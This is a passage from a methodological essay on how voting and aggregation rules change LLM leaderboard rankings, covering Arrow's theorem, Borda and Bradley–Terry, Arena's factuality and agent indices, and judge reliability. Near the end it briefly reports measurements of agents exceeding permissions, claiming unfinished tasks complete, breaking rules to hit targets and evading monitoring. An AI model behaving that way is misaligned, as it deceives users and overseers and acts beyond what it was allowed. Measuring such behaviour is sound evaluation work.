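- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of ballots.
- **Social ordering:** the result is a ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every prompt ranks X above Y, so does the result.
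- **Non-dictatorship:** no single prompt decides every comparison on which it has a strict preference.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of X and Y depends only on how each prompt orders X and Y.

Arrow proved that with three or more systems and at least two voters, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Independence requires a rule to decide each pair separately. Deciding pairs by majority can produce a cycle, and Arrow's proof shows that every other way of deciding them also breaks one of the conditions. This problem doesn't arise with two systems, so a study that compares one new method with one old one can count which wins more prompts.

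Each aggregation rule has to give something up.

| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority verdict on each pair | Social ordering |
| Borda, average win rate, Bradley–Terry on a full round robin | Independence |
| Copeland, Kemeny, Soft Condorcet Optimization | Independence |
| Win rate against a fixed anchor | Independence and weak Pareto |
| Ranking by one chosen prompt | Non-dictatorship |
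| Majority verdicts, used only where the ballots can't form a cycle | Unrestricted domain |

The third row holds because, in a cycle, any ranking of the three systems must reverse or tie at least one pair that the majority decided. These rules follow the majority when there are only two systems, so removing the third system reverses that pair's order or breaks the tie.

When systems are compared with a fixed anchor, adding one to the leaderboard can't change the order of the others, which is the kind of independence most evaluators care about. But this method fails Arrow's stricter independence condition, because the order of X and Y depends on how each compares with a third system, the anchor. It also fails weak Pareto. In the five-vote case, A beats B every time, but if the anchor lost to both on every prompt, each would have a win rate of 100% and they would tie.

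### How scores escape the theorem

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. The mean score also uses the size of the differences between scores, and it has all the properties that Arrow wanted. It always yields a ranking, respects unanimity and doesn't let any single prompt dictate the result. Adding a system doesn't change the order of the others, provided that the judge scores each answer separately.

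Arrow knew that adding numbers would avoid the problem, but wrote that it seemed "to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's. The same objection applies when an evaluator adds points from prompts with different units, where, as we saw, a single prompt can determine the result.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much the choice of unit matters in practice. They treated each task in a benchmark as a voter and imagined replacing some of the correct answers in its key with random ones. On a yes-or-no task, randomising half of the key would turn accuracies of 90% and 80% into about 70% and 65%. The better model would still lead, but by half as much, so the task would have half as much influence on the average.

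They then searched for the amounts of noise that would change the overall ranking most. The noise they found reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models on OpenLLM, a leaderboard that averages six tasks, and 11% on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. These are worst cases, in which the search could randomise almost all of a task's answers. When at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, the noise still reversed 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM.

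OpenLLM's tasks also disagreed much more about which models were best. Across seven benchmarks that average scores, plus three artificial or single-task ones for comparison, the correlation between disagreement among tasks and sensitivity to noise was 0.96. Some connection is inevitable, because changing the weights can't affect the result if all tasks rank the models identically. But the correlation is strong enough to concern evaluators who average scores over very different prompts.

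### How often added systems change the order

Zhang and Hardt also give an example of the other side of the dilemma, in which adding a model breaks a tie. The example has three models, ranked on each of nine tasks.

| Tasks | Before | After adding model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 start with ten wins each. Adding model 4 doesn't change how any task ranks the original three models. Model 4 loses to model 2 on all nine tasks and to model 1 on six, so model 2 finishes with 19 wins and model 1 with 16.

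The majority verdicts among those three form a cycle, since model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four. The Kemeny rule resolves the cycle by overriding the narrowest verdict and ranks them 1, 2, 3. If model 2 is then removed, model 3 moves ahead of model 1.

Zhang and Hardt tested how often such changes could happen on real leaderboards. They took the top fifth of the models on eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate and searched for weaker models whose inclusion would change the order. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model could move by at least half the length of the list. Such a move can be small, because seven of the eleven benchmarks came from an image-generation leaderboard with 26 models, where the top fifth is five models and half the length is two places.

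In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) added systems at random instead of using a search. They started with two random systems from a leaderboard, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the ranking. They repeated this 50 times on GLUE, with 30 systems, and on its harder successor SuperGLUE, with 22. The table also shows how many systems had tied scores on GLUE.

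| Rule | Changes, GLUE | Changes, SuperGLUE | Tied systems, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Plurality (number of first places) | 5.3 | 2.0 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 | 0 |

Copeland was much more stable than Borda. Plurality was also somewhat more stable than Borda, but it left 25 of 30 systems tied, so few positions could change.

On SuperGLUE, an AI system ranked first by mean score and Borda, but the human baseline ranked first by Copeland and plurality. On GLUE, the human baseline ranked 15th by mean score but second by plurality, because people had the best results on a few tasks. Headlines about AI systems overtaking people on these tests therefore depended partly on averaging the scores.

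When all tasks had equal weight, no system on SuperGLUE was a Condorcet winner. Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of the 22 systems could become one if the evaluator chose the task weights. For example, giving half the weight to each of two reading tests would make Google's T5 model a Condorcet winner. An evaluator who uses majority rule therefore still has to decide which prompts matter.

### When majority rule is consistent

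Some collections of ballots can't produce a cycle. The best-known are single-peaked, which means the systems can be arranged along a line so that every voter has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. For instance, if the voters are prompts and the line runs from the shortest answers to the longest, short answers might rank first on one prompt and medium ones on another, but no prompt could rank both extremes above the middle. With an odd number of voters, majority verdicts on single-peaked ballots always form a ranking and meet all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

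Both five-ballot examples are single-peaked, with the options arranged along a line as A, B, C in the first and B, A, C in the second. Only majority rule benefits from this. In the second example, the win rate still puts A ahead of C, and removing B still reverses that order.

Gordienko and colleagues tested how often real benchmarks satisfy the condition. They used HELM's results on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, and treated measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. By trying different sets of three models and three measures, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

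They then checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures.

| Measures used | Combinations that are single-peaked in all 57 subjects |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 40.9% |
| Accuracy measures only | 99.0% |
| At least one measure of time or length | 33.1% |

The 99% figure is not very informative, because the four accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they match an answer to the key. Many of the combinations also had just three to five models, and the condition held less often when there were more models.

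Majority verdicts can form a ranking even when the ballots aren't single-peaked. Of 80 machine-learning datasets from OpenML, only four met any of the three conditions that Gordienko and colleagues studied, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking and another 21 had a model that beat every other model. Testing the majority verdicts directly is therefore more useful than testing for single-peakedness.

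If there is no overall winner, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of systems whose members all beat every system outside it. In the nine-task example, before model 4 was added, that group would contain all three models. This may disappoint readers who want a single winner, but it is more accurate than a ranking that depends on which other systems were included.

### The case for Borda

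A win rate over the whole field can still be the better choice, because it uses information that a direct comparison leaves out. In the five-vote case, B ranks between A and C on the two prompts where A beats C, while C ranks directly above A on the other three. If B is a typical system, this suggests that A's advantages are larger than C's. Borda counts them as larger, which fits with A never finishing last and C finishing last twice.

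The inference is only as reliable as the field of competitors. If a developer had entered B to help A, as in the B-lite example, B's position would be poor evidence of quality.

Borda also makes better use of noisy verdicts. Suppose system X has a 52% chance of beating each of 19 equally good rivals on any prompt. After 100 prompts, how likely are we to rank X above one particular rival, Y?

| Source of the noise | Direct majority | Total wins |
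|---|---|---|
| The judge makes a separate random error in each comparison | 66% | 90% |
| Each system's answers vary in quality, and the judge ranks them correctly | 66% | 68% |

In the first row, total wins count 3,700 verdicts about X or Y, while the direct comparison uses only 100. In the second row, the quality of each answer follows a bell curve. An answer that happens to be good then beats many rivals at once, so the extra verdicts add much less information. Borda's advantage is therefore largest when the judge is unreliable, and running more prompts helps more when the answers themselves vary.

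These calculations assume a full round robin. When Lanctot and colleagues simulated tournaments of four-player games in which many pairs never met, Borda was among the least accurate methods tested, especially when players tended to meet others of similar skill. Borda gives a system that plays more games more chances to collect points, so Bradley–Terry is the more sensible choice for a site like Arena.

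A published comparison of alignment methods would ideally include the full table of head-to-head results. Readers could then compute the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rankings themselves and see whether the winner depends on including a weak competitor.

### Duplicated prompts

Duplicating a prompt can also change a ranking without changing any answers. If the original five-prompt example contained prompt 1 three times, there would be four ballots with the order A, B, C and three with the order C, B, A. A would then win eight of its 14 pairwise comparisons, B seven and C six, and A would be the Condorcet winner.

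Some voting rules resist copied candidates, but voting theorists generally don't want to ignore copied votes, because two people who agree should count twice. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an open leaderboard needs protection from both kinds of copying, since anyone can submit the same kind of prompt repeatedly.

They tested this with 17 models and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The same model ranked first. They then added copies of prompts on which it did badly, and by 250 copies it had fallen well down the Elo ranking.

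Their remedy replaces the average over prompts with a game for three players.

1. One player chooses a prompt, a second (the "king") chooses a model, and a third (the "rebel") chooses a model to oppose it.
2. The king scores between −1 and 1, depending on how strongly the judge prefers the king's model. The rebel gets the opposite score, or −1 for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player scores more when the judge has a strong preference either way.
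3. A computer finds an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, usually random mixtures of choices, that no player can improve on by changing strategy alone.
4. A model's rating is what the king would gain or lose by switching to it.

A game like this can have many equilibria, and the usual way of selecting one starts by spreading weight evenly across the choices, so copies can affect the result again. If there is one copy of prompt P and nine of prompt Q, an even spread gives Q 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues use a different measure of spread that treats identical prompts as one, so P and Q start with half each. With this change, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even after they added 500 copies.

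The method protects against deliberate repetition, but it also discards information about what people ask for. If half of all users want help with emails, an evaluator may want emails to count for half of the result. The method identifies copies by their effect on the players' scores rather than their wording, so prompts 3 and 4 in the five-prompt example would count as copies even if one were about tax law and the other about gardening. Removing near-identical text before the evaluation would be simpler and would leave common requests with their full weight.

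Copies may also influence what developers build. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, developers who kept adding the model with the highest Elo rating concentrated on whichever skill was most common in the prompts. Those who maximised the equilibrium rating continued to improve a range of skills.

### Electorates that look the same

All the pairwise voting rules discussed so far, from Borda to Kemeny, need only how many times each system beat each of the others. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show what these totals can leave out. In it, two groups of users rank six models, a to f.

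In the first group, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second group, users are split evenly among ten different rankings. In both groups, the earlier letter wins every pairing by 60% to 40%. Bradley–Terry, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny would therefore all rank the models from a to f in both groups.

Suppose each user tries the top three models. In the second group, every user finds their favourite, which is a, b or c. In the first group, 40% of users find only the three models they like least. Putting f second would let every user in that group find their favourite in the top two.

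Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A top-k list meets this standard if, for each model outside the list, no more than 1/k of users prefer that model to every model on the list. For a top-three list the limit is 33%, so the list a, b, c fails in the first group, where 40% of users prefer f to all three. A pluralistic leaderboard is designed to meet the standard at every list length.

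To find such a ranking, a leaderboard has to collect several votes from the same person, because single votes from different people can't distinguish the two groups. The number of votes needed per person grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. The proven guarantee is weak. For a single list, it allows the dissatisfied share to reach about 16 times the ideal limit, so it rules out nothing when the list has 16 models or fewer.

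The method did much better in simulations based on Arena votes. Haghtalab and colleagues created artificial users whose tastes clustered around the rankings for 20 prompt categories. Bradley–Terry's top five failed the standard when users stayed fairly close to their category's ranking, and its top four failed when they stayed very close. The new rankings met the standard at every length. Bradley–Terry also met it when tastes within each category varied widely, because there were no large groups with a shared complaint.

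It is less certain whether real users form such groups. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* examined about 89,000 Arena votes and found that model rankings varied greatly by language. The top five models moved 5 to 14 places on average between the overall ranking and the rankings for language families. Grok 4, one of the five, ranked last of 52 models on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the analysis fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes.

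The same analysis found that five rankings together could "cover" 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the rankings predicts it closely enough. Using several rankings raises coverage almost automatically, because a ranking with large gaps between competitors and its exact reverse would together cover nearly every vote that had a winner. A fairer test would assign each voter to a ranking in advance, for example by language, and check how well that ranking predicts votes not used to fit it.

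## Combining several criteria and several judges

A voter on Arena weighs helpfulness, accuracy and tone privately and reports a single preference. Evaluators who want to know why one answer won can ask for a verdict on each quality, or have several judges compare the same answers. They must then combine verdicts across criteria or judges as well as across prompts, and the order of these steps can change the winner.

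### Averaging first or comparing first

Suppose three judges each score one answer from method X and one from method Y.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 6 | 6 | **7.0** |
| Y | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6.3 |

As in the five-prompt example, adding up points and counting wins give different winners. X has the higher average score, but two of the three judges score Y higher, so Y wins by majority. If a point from judge 1 counts for less than half as much as a point from either of the others, Y also has the higher average.

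The order of the steps can matter even when we ignore the size of the gaps between scores. In the next table, one judge picks the better method on three criteria for each of three prompts.

| | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Majority on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | X | X | Y | **X** |
| Prompt 2 | X | Y | X | **X** |
| Prompt 3 | Y | Y | Y | **Y** |
| Majority on the criterion | **X** | **Y** | **Y** | |

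X wins two of the three prompts, but Y wins two of the three criteria. Voting theorists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Counting all nine verdicts together favours Y by five to four, because Y wins on all three criteria in prompt 3, which then count as three verdicts instead of one prompt win.

Averaging over criteria and then prompts gives the same result as the reverse if every prompt has a score on every criterion and the weights are fixed. The order matters when some scores are missing. For example, a poem may contain no factual claims, so a factuality score often covers fewer prompts than a helpfulness score.

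### What a weight does

A weighted composite multiplies a system's score on each criterion by a weight and adds the results. X beats Y if

Σ over criteria c of w(c) × [s(X, c) − s(Y, c)] > 0.

If method X is at least as good as method Y on every criterion and better on one, no positive weights can put Y ahead. If each method is better on some criterion, the ranking depends on the weights. An evaluator can therefore report the range of weights over which the same method leads, which is more informative than a single total.

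A criterion on which models' scores barely differ has little influence on the combined result, whatever its stated weight, as with HELM's novel-summarising task. Dividing each criterion's scores by their spread would even this out, but then adding one terrible model could rescale the other models' scores.

Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes the weights of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Version 5, released in October, gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Moving five percentage points of weight from one test to another would erase that lead if Opus's margin were 20 points smaller on the test that gained weight. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 with the new version, but the tests and the weights changed together, so the weights may explain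 little of the increase.

Weights matter less when the same models do well on every criterion. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 alignment behaviours, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found that a general factor explained much of the variation. Changing the weights therefore shouldn't change the broad order of models much, though two models with similar totals could still swap places.

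Any weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. If that is unacceptable, an evaluator can set a minimum for a criterion or leave it out of the total. Princeton's *Methodology* for measuring the reliability of AI agents averages consistency, predictability and robustness but reports safety separately, because it measures something "qualitatively different". Separate reporting seems right for rare, serious harms.

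### Arena's factuality ranking

In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that mixes visitors' votes with fact-checking. Arena describes the method as follows.

1. Take a random sample of comparisons and extract the claims in each answer that someone could check on the web.
2. Have search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and average these probabilities within each answer.
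3. Turn the gap between the two averages into a soft win for the more accurate answer. A fixed constant controls how quickly a larger gap becomes a clearer win. Arena chose it so that the factuality results vary as much as the human votes do.
4. Fit one Bradley–Terry rating per model to both kinds of result, with weight w on factuality and 1 − w on votes. The default w is 25%.

The third step corrects for differences in units between the criteria. Without it, the factuality results might all be close to 50% and have much less influence than their weight is meant to give them.

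The effect of w is easiest to see with two models, if we leave out the small penalty the fit places on extreme ratings. The fitted chance that the first beats the second is then

(1 − w) × share of votes won + w × average factuality result.

Suppose the first model wins 55% of the votes but averages 40% on factuality. At the default weight of w = 25%, its combined result is 51.25%, so it stays ahead. It would fall behind only if w exceeded one third. A model with 53% of the votes and the same factuality result would already be behind at the default weight.

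Arena also plotted every model's score as w goes from 0 to 100%. The votes and fact-checks stay the same throughout, so any change in the ranking comes from the aggregation rule. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as w rises. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or stay level, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. The votes and fact-checks have only a weak positive correlation, so the choice of w matters a great deal.

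Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defends 25% as enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while still respecting what people prefer. It argues against 100% because the fact-checking is "very pedantic" and a model could get a perfect record by making no claims. These are good arguments against the extremes, but they would support 15% or 40% about as well.

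The treatment of answers without checkable claims also affects the ranking. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the comparison counts as a tie when those claims are true overall and as a loss for that answer when they are false. A model that makes no checkable claims therefore never loses on factuality. Arena relies on the votes to penalize such answers when they are unhelpful.

Averaging within an answer has a similar effect. An answer with one true claim scores 100%, and an answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 90%, although the second is far more informative. Counting true claims would rank the second answer higher.

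### Arena's agent rankings

Arena's agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses no head-to-head votes. Each session goes to a randomly chosen model, which works on a visitor's task with tools such as web search and a command line. Arena then calculates a treatment effect for each of several signals, meaning the difference that using this model makes compared with using an average one. In simplified form,

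effect of model i = average outcome in i's sessions − average of all the models' averages.

The actual calculation also adjusts for how often each model was chosen and gives more weight to recent sessions. Arena computes the effects separately for each signal and then averages them.

The June version had five signals. The Agent Arena Index, which replaced it on 18 November, has four with equal weights, as Arena (2026) explains on its help pages:

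- **Task Completion:** how often users confirm that the task is done.
- **Praise vs Complaint:** whether users' messages contain more explicit praise than complaint.
- **Steerability:** how well the model responds to users' corrections.
- **Bash Reliability:** how well the model avoids its own mistakes on the command line.

The missing signal is tool hallucination, which penalised agents for calling tools that don't exist. Removing it raised the weight of each remaining signal from 20% to 25%.

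Arena warns that rankings can shift when a new model joins, because every score is relative to the average model. With the simplified formula, a strong newcomer would lower every other model's effect by the same amount, so their order wouldn't change. This is an advantage over a mean win rate, where a newcomer can reorder the others. The advantage could disappear if the conversion to index points divides each signal by its spread across models. In August, Arena (2026) still reported the effects as percentages, with Claude Opus 5 at 12.19% above average, but the new index has scores such as 1,487.

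Claude Fable 5.2 received that score on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which applies the same four signals to coding sessions. The figures are from 22 November, when the index covered 69 models.

| Model | Coding Index | Task Completion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | **1,487** | 1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | **1,346** |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,327 | 1,303 |
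| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1,313 | 1,277 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1,279 | 1,298 |

Fable leads the composite by 107 points, but Sonnet leads on task completion. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of its predecessor on the composite and behind it on task completion.

If the index is a plain average of the four signal scores, we can work out how much weight on task completion would reverse each pair's order. Fable must average about 1,537 on the other three signals and Sonnet about 1,323, so Sonnet would overtake Fable only if task completion had more than 96% of the weight. GPT-6 Astra would overtake GPT-6.2 Astra at about 71%. Fable therefore stays first under almost any weights, unless a reader cares only about task completion, where Sonnet leads by just eight points.

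Arena scores misbehaviour in a separate Alignment Index, so a model can't make up for deleting someone's files by earning more praise. The index records three kinds of failure in real agent sessions: acting beyond the user's request or permissions, attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and claiming that an unfinished task is complete. Arena (2026) introduced it on 8 October with 27 models and 90,000 sessions, and named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers.

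### Scores that count only failures

Until the autumn of 2026, two of the agent signals were flawed because their denominators included only occasions when something had gone wrong, so a model gained nothing by avoiding mistakes. Steerability measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Bash Recovery, since renamed Bash Reliability, measured how many turns a model needed to recover from a command-line error.

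Suppose two models each take 1,000 turns.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that the user corrects | 200 | 20 |
| Corrections followed by a good fix | 160 | 12 |
| Share of corrections fixed | **80%** | 60% |
| Share of all turns without an unfixed mistake | 96.0% | **99.2%** |

X fixes a larger share of its mistakes than Y does, but it leaves 40 unfixed and Y leaves eight. Y's mistakes may also be harder to fix, because Y may already avoid the easy ones.

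The old denominators also weakened the causal method. Random assignment makes the models' full sets of sessions comparable, but a model's behaviour partly determines which of its sessions contain a failure, so comparing only those sessions means comparing different kinds of task.

On 30 September, Arena changed Steerability to cover every turn it can judge. Repeated corrections still count more heavily than ones the model resolves at once. Arena explained that the old score didn't capture that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections. On 12 October, it replaced recovery time with the number of failures per command-line call, so a session without failures now helps a model.

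Arena reported that "many models have shifted" after the October change but didn't name them. Even a list of those models wouldn't isolate the effect of the new denominator, because Arena also changed how it detects failures. Its simple rules had flagged some correct tests and empty searches as errors and missed errors hidden inside longer commands, so Arena replaced them with an AI judge. Separating the two effects would require applying the new formula to the old failure labels.

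The new denominator, the number of calls, also has weaknesses. Five failures are 10% of 50 calls but 5% of 100, so an agent can lower its failure rate by making many trivial calls. The June version also penalised an agent for giving up after an error, while the new rate counts giving up as a single failure.

### How often and how badly

A misbehaviour rate counts every incident equally, just as a win rate counts every win equally. *ODCV-Bench*, a benchmark of 40 scenarios that tempt AI agents to break rules to meet a performance target, rates the severity of each violation from 0 to 5. It reports both the misalignment rate, which is the share of scenarios rated 3 or more, and the average severity across all scenarios.

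The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent has a severity of 3 in 12 scenarios, another has a severity of 5 in 8, and both score 0 in all the others.

| | Misalignment rate | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve moderate violations | 30% | 0.9 |
| Eight extreme violations | **20%** | 1.0 |
| Better agent | The second | The first |

If severities are whole numbers, an agent with misalignment rate r has an average severity between 3r and 2 + 3r. The average is lowest when every violation at or above the threshold is a 3 and everything else is a 0, and highest when those violations are 5s and everything else is a 2. These ranges overlap for any two agents whose rates are less than 67 percentage points apart, so a lower rate seldom guarantees a lower average. In practice, the rate and the average will usually rank agents the same way, because agents that misbehave often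 are likely to do so at every level of severity.

Averaging severity ratings treats the steps on the scale as equal, so five violations rated 1 count the same as one rated 5. An evaluator can avoid this by counting severe cases separately. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of them, and severe cases of evading monitoring in a similar share. The AI judge flagged whether a behaviour was present and then whether it was severe. To count as severe, the misconduct had to be blatant, persistent or malicious, or have significant consequences, such as destructive actions that are hard to reverse.

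Comparing models with failure rates this low takes a lot of data. The Alignment Index has about 3,300 sessions per model on average, which is too few to statistically distinguish a model that fails in 2.0% of sessions from one that fails in 2.5%. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.7 points.

### Judges of unequal reliability

Counting every judge equally wastes information if some are much better than others. Suppose one judge picks the better answer 90% of the time and two others do so 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. The best rule gives a judge with accuracy a the weight log[a / (1 − a)]. Here the first judge's weight exceeds the other two combined, so that judge always decides the result, which is right 90% of the time. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the weighted vote always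 matches the majority vote, which is right 83% of the time.

Evaluators seldom know these accuracies, but they can estimate them together with the systems' strengths. A model called Crowd-BT adds one number per judge, η, to Bradley–Terry:

P(judge q prefers i to k) = η_q × p_ik + (1 − η_q) × (1 − p_ik),

where p_ik is the usual Bradley–Terry probability that i beats k. A judge with η = 1 follows the systems' strengths, a judge with η = ½ chooses at random, and a judge below ½ tends to choose the worse system. Another version multiplies the strength gap θᵢ − θₖ by a separate factor for each judge, so that a reliable judge responds more sharply to the same gap. Both differ from the many-facet Rasch model, which corrects for a judge's severity but not for carelessness.

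The fitting can start by treating all judges as equal and estimating the strengths. The next step is to compare each judge's verdicts with those strengths, give more weight to the judges that match best, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. This requires no answer key, but the model relies on the assumptions that there is one true order, that judges err independently, and that most judges do better than chance.

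With three judges of the kind in the example, we can see how agreement alone reveals accuracy. Write c₁₂ for the share of answer pairs on which judges 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), and the same holds for the other pairs of judges, so

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃.

The 90% judge agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the others agree with each other 52% of the time. The formula gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so a₁ is 90%, the correct value.

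The main objection is that this method can rate a judge as bad for correctly disagreeing with the others. This could happen if judges 2 and 3 are still right only 60% of the time but now agree with each other on 90% of the pairs, perhaps because both favor long answers.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if judges 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | **90%** | **90%** | 59% |
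| Judges 2 and 3 | 60% | 60% | **95%** |

The estimates now rank the judges in reverse order of accuracy. An evaluator who drops judge 1 as unreliable would lower the panel's accuracy from 64% to 60%, whereas relying on judge 1 alone would raise it to 90%. More verdicts from the same three judges would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

Shared errors are a realistic worry with AI judges. Arena found in September 2026 that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, so a panel with several versions of one model could easily share a preference for that model's answers. Human panels have the same problem when one doctor and several laypeople assess medical advice. Some dissenters aren't mistaken but want something different from an answer, which the model cannot represent.

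A small set of trusted verdicts is the best protection, since an evaluator can use it to measure each judge's accuracy directly. It should cover each criterion separately, because a good judge of style may be a poor judge of facts. Without such a set, evaluators should publish the equal-weight ranking next to the weighted one and examine the prompts where the lowest-weighted judge disagreed with the rest.

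## How often the winner changes when only the arithmetic changes

To measure how often the choice of aggregation rule changes the winner, researchers combine the same real scores in several ways and count how often a different system comes first. Invented examples can show only that two rules may produce different winners.

### 296 evaluations and three rules

The most direct count of how often the winner changes predates the widespread use of AI judges. *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked the systems in 296 evaluations of translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue. The scores came from 18 automatic metrics, such as BLEU, which measures how much of a system's wording matches a reference text. The systems were ranked by mean, by median and by a Bradley–Terry fit that counted the higher score on each item as a win.

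| Rules compared | Pairs of systems in a different order | Evaluations with a different winner | Evaluations with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 4% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean and Bradley–Terry | 9% | **40%** | 49% |
| Median and Bradley–Terry | 9% | **41%** | 55% |

Peyrard and colleagues summarize their results by saying that changing how scores are combined changes the winner in about 30% of evaluations, but switching between averaging and Bradley–Terry changed it in 40%. They reached the same conclusions when they replaced Bradley–Terry with Elo or TrueSkill.

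They illustrate the disagreement with a system that loses on every item but one, yet has the same mean as its rival and a higher median. These invented scores have the same properties.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 8.2 | **10** |
| T | 6 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 8.2 | 7 |

T scores higher than S on the first four items, so Bradley–Terry ranks it first. The means are equal because T leads by a total of six points on those items and trails by six on the last. S has the higher median, but this compares S's score on item 3 with T's score on item 2.

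With two systems, the mean picks the one favored by the average of the per-item score differences, and Bradley–Terry picks the one favored by their median. Comparing the two systems' median scores instead ignores which scores belong to the same item. Peyrard and colleagues show that none of these three results implies either of the others.

The rules agreed more often on larger test sets, but Bradley–Terry still ordered about 10% of pairs differently from the mean and the median, however many items there were. Peyrard and colleagues attribute this remaining disagreement to tests that mix different types of item, such as easy and hard ones. Disagreement among the rules was largest for BLEU and smaller for newer metrics such as BERTScore, so these percentages may not apply to AI judges.

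Many of the changed winners probably had small leads. The difference was significant for only 41% of pairs under a paired t-test, the standard test for a difference in means on the same items.

Peyrard and colleagues recommend Bradley–Terry. They argue that to trust the mean over Bradley–Terry, an evaluator must believe that the better system does worse on most items, which they find unintuitive. That belief seems reasonable to us if a few answers could do serious harm. They reply that a test should include more hard items if those matter more. This works for topics an evaluator can identify in advance, but less well for failures that nobody has predicted.

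### Strong and weak AI judges

Gao and colleagues tested the same rules on AI judges' scores for 18 systems. The table shows how closely each ranking matched Chatbot Arena's, measured by the rank correlation described earlier.

| Judge and prompts | Mean | Median | Wins or Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AlpacaEval | 0.85 | **0.88** | **0.88** |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard | **0.96** | **0.96** | 0.94 |
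| GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.85 | **0.88** | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Arena-Hard | **0.95** | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, AlpacaEval | 0.56 | 0.18 | **0.88** |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arena-Hard | 0.69 | 0.54 | **0.72** |
| Mixtral 8x7B, AlpacaEval | 0.21 | 0.40 | **0.48** |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Arena-Hard | **0.67** | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Changing the rule moved the correlation by less than 0.04 for the two GPT-4 models, but by 0.70 for Llama on AlpacaEval's prompts.

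Wins and Bradley–Terry share a column because their correlations were identical for each of the four judges, as we would expect when every pair of systems is compared equally often. The correlations differed when the judges used five-label verdicts. With Mixtral as the judge on Arena-Hard's prompts, for example, the correlation was 0.73 for Bradley–Terry and 0.62 for wins, presumably because the two methods handled ties or strong preferences differently.

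Because the weaker judges' scores are bunched, as described earlier, many systems end up with the same median, which makes the median almost useless. The mean includes the small differences, but a few large ones can outweigh them.

Suppose a judge gives nearly every answer an 8. On 500 prompts, one system scores a point higher than its rival on 20 and a point lower on five, so it leads by 15 points in total. If the judge also gives three of that system's other answers a 1 instead of an 8 because of a formatting fault, the system loses 21 points and falls behind on the mean, but it still wins 20 prompts to eight.

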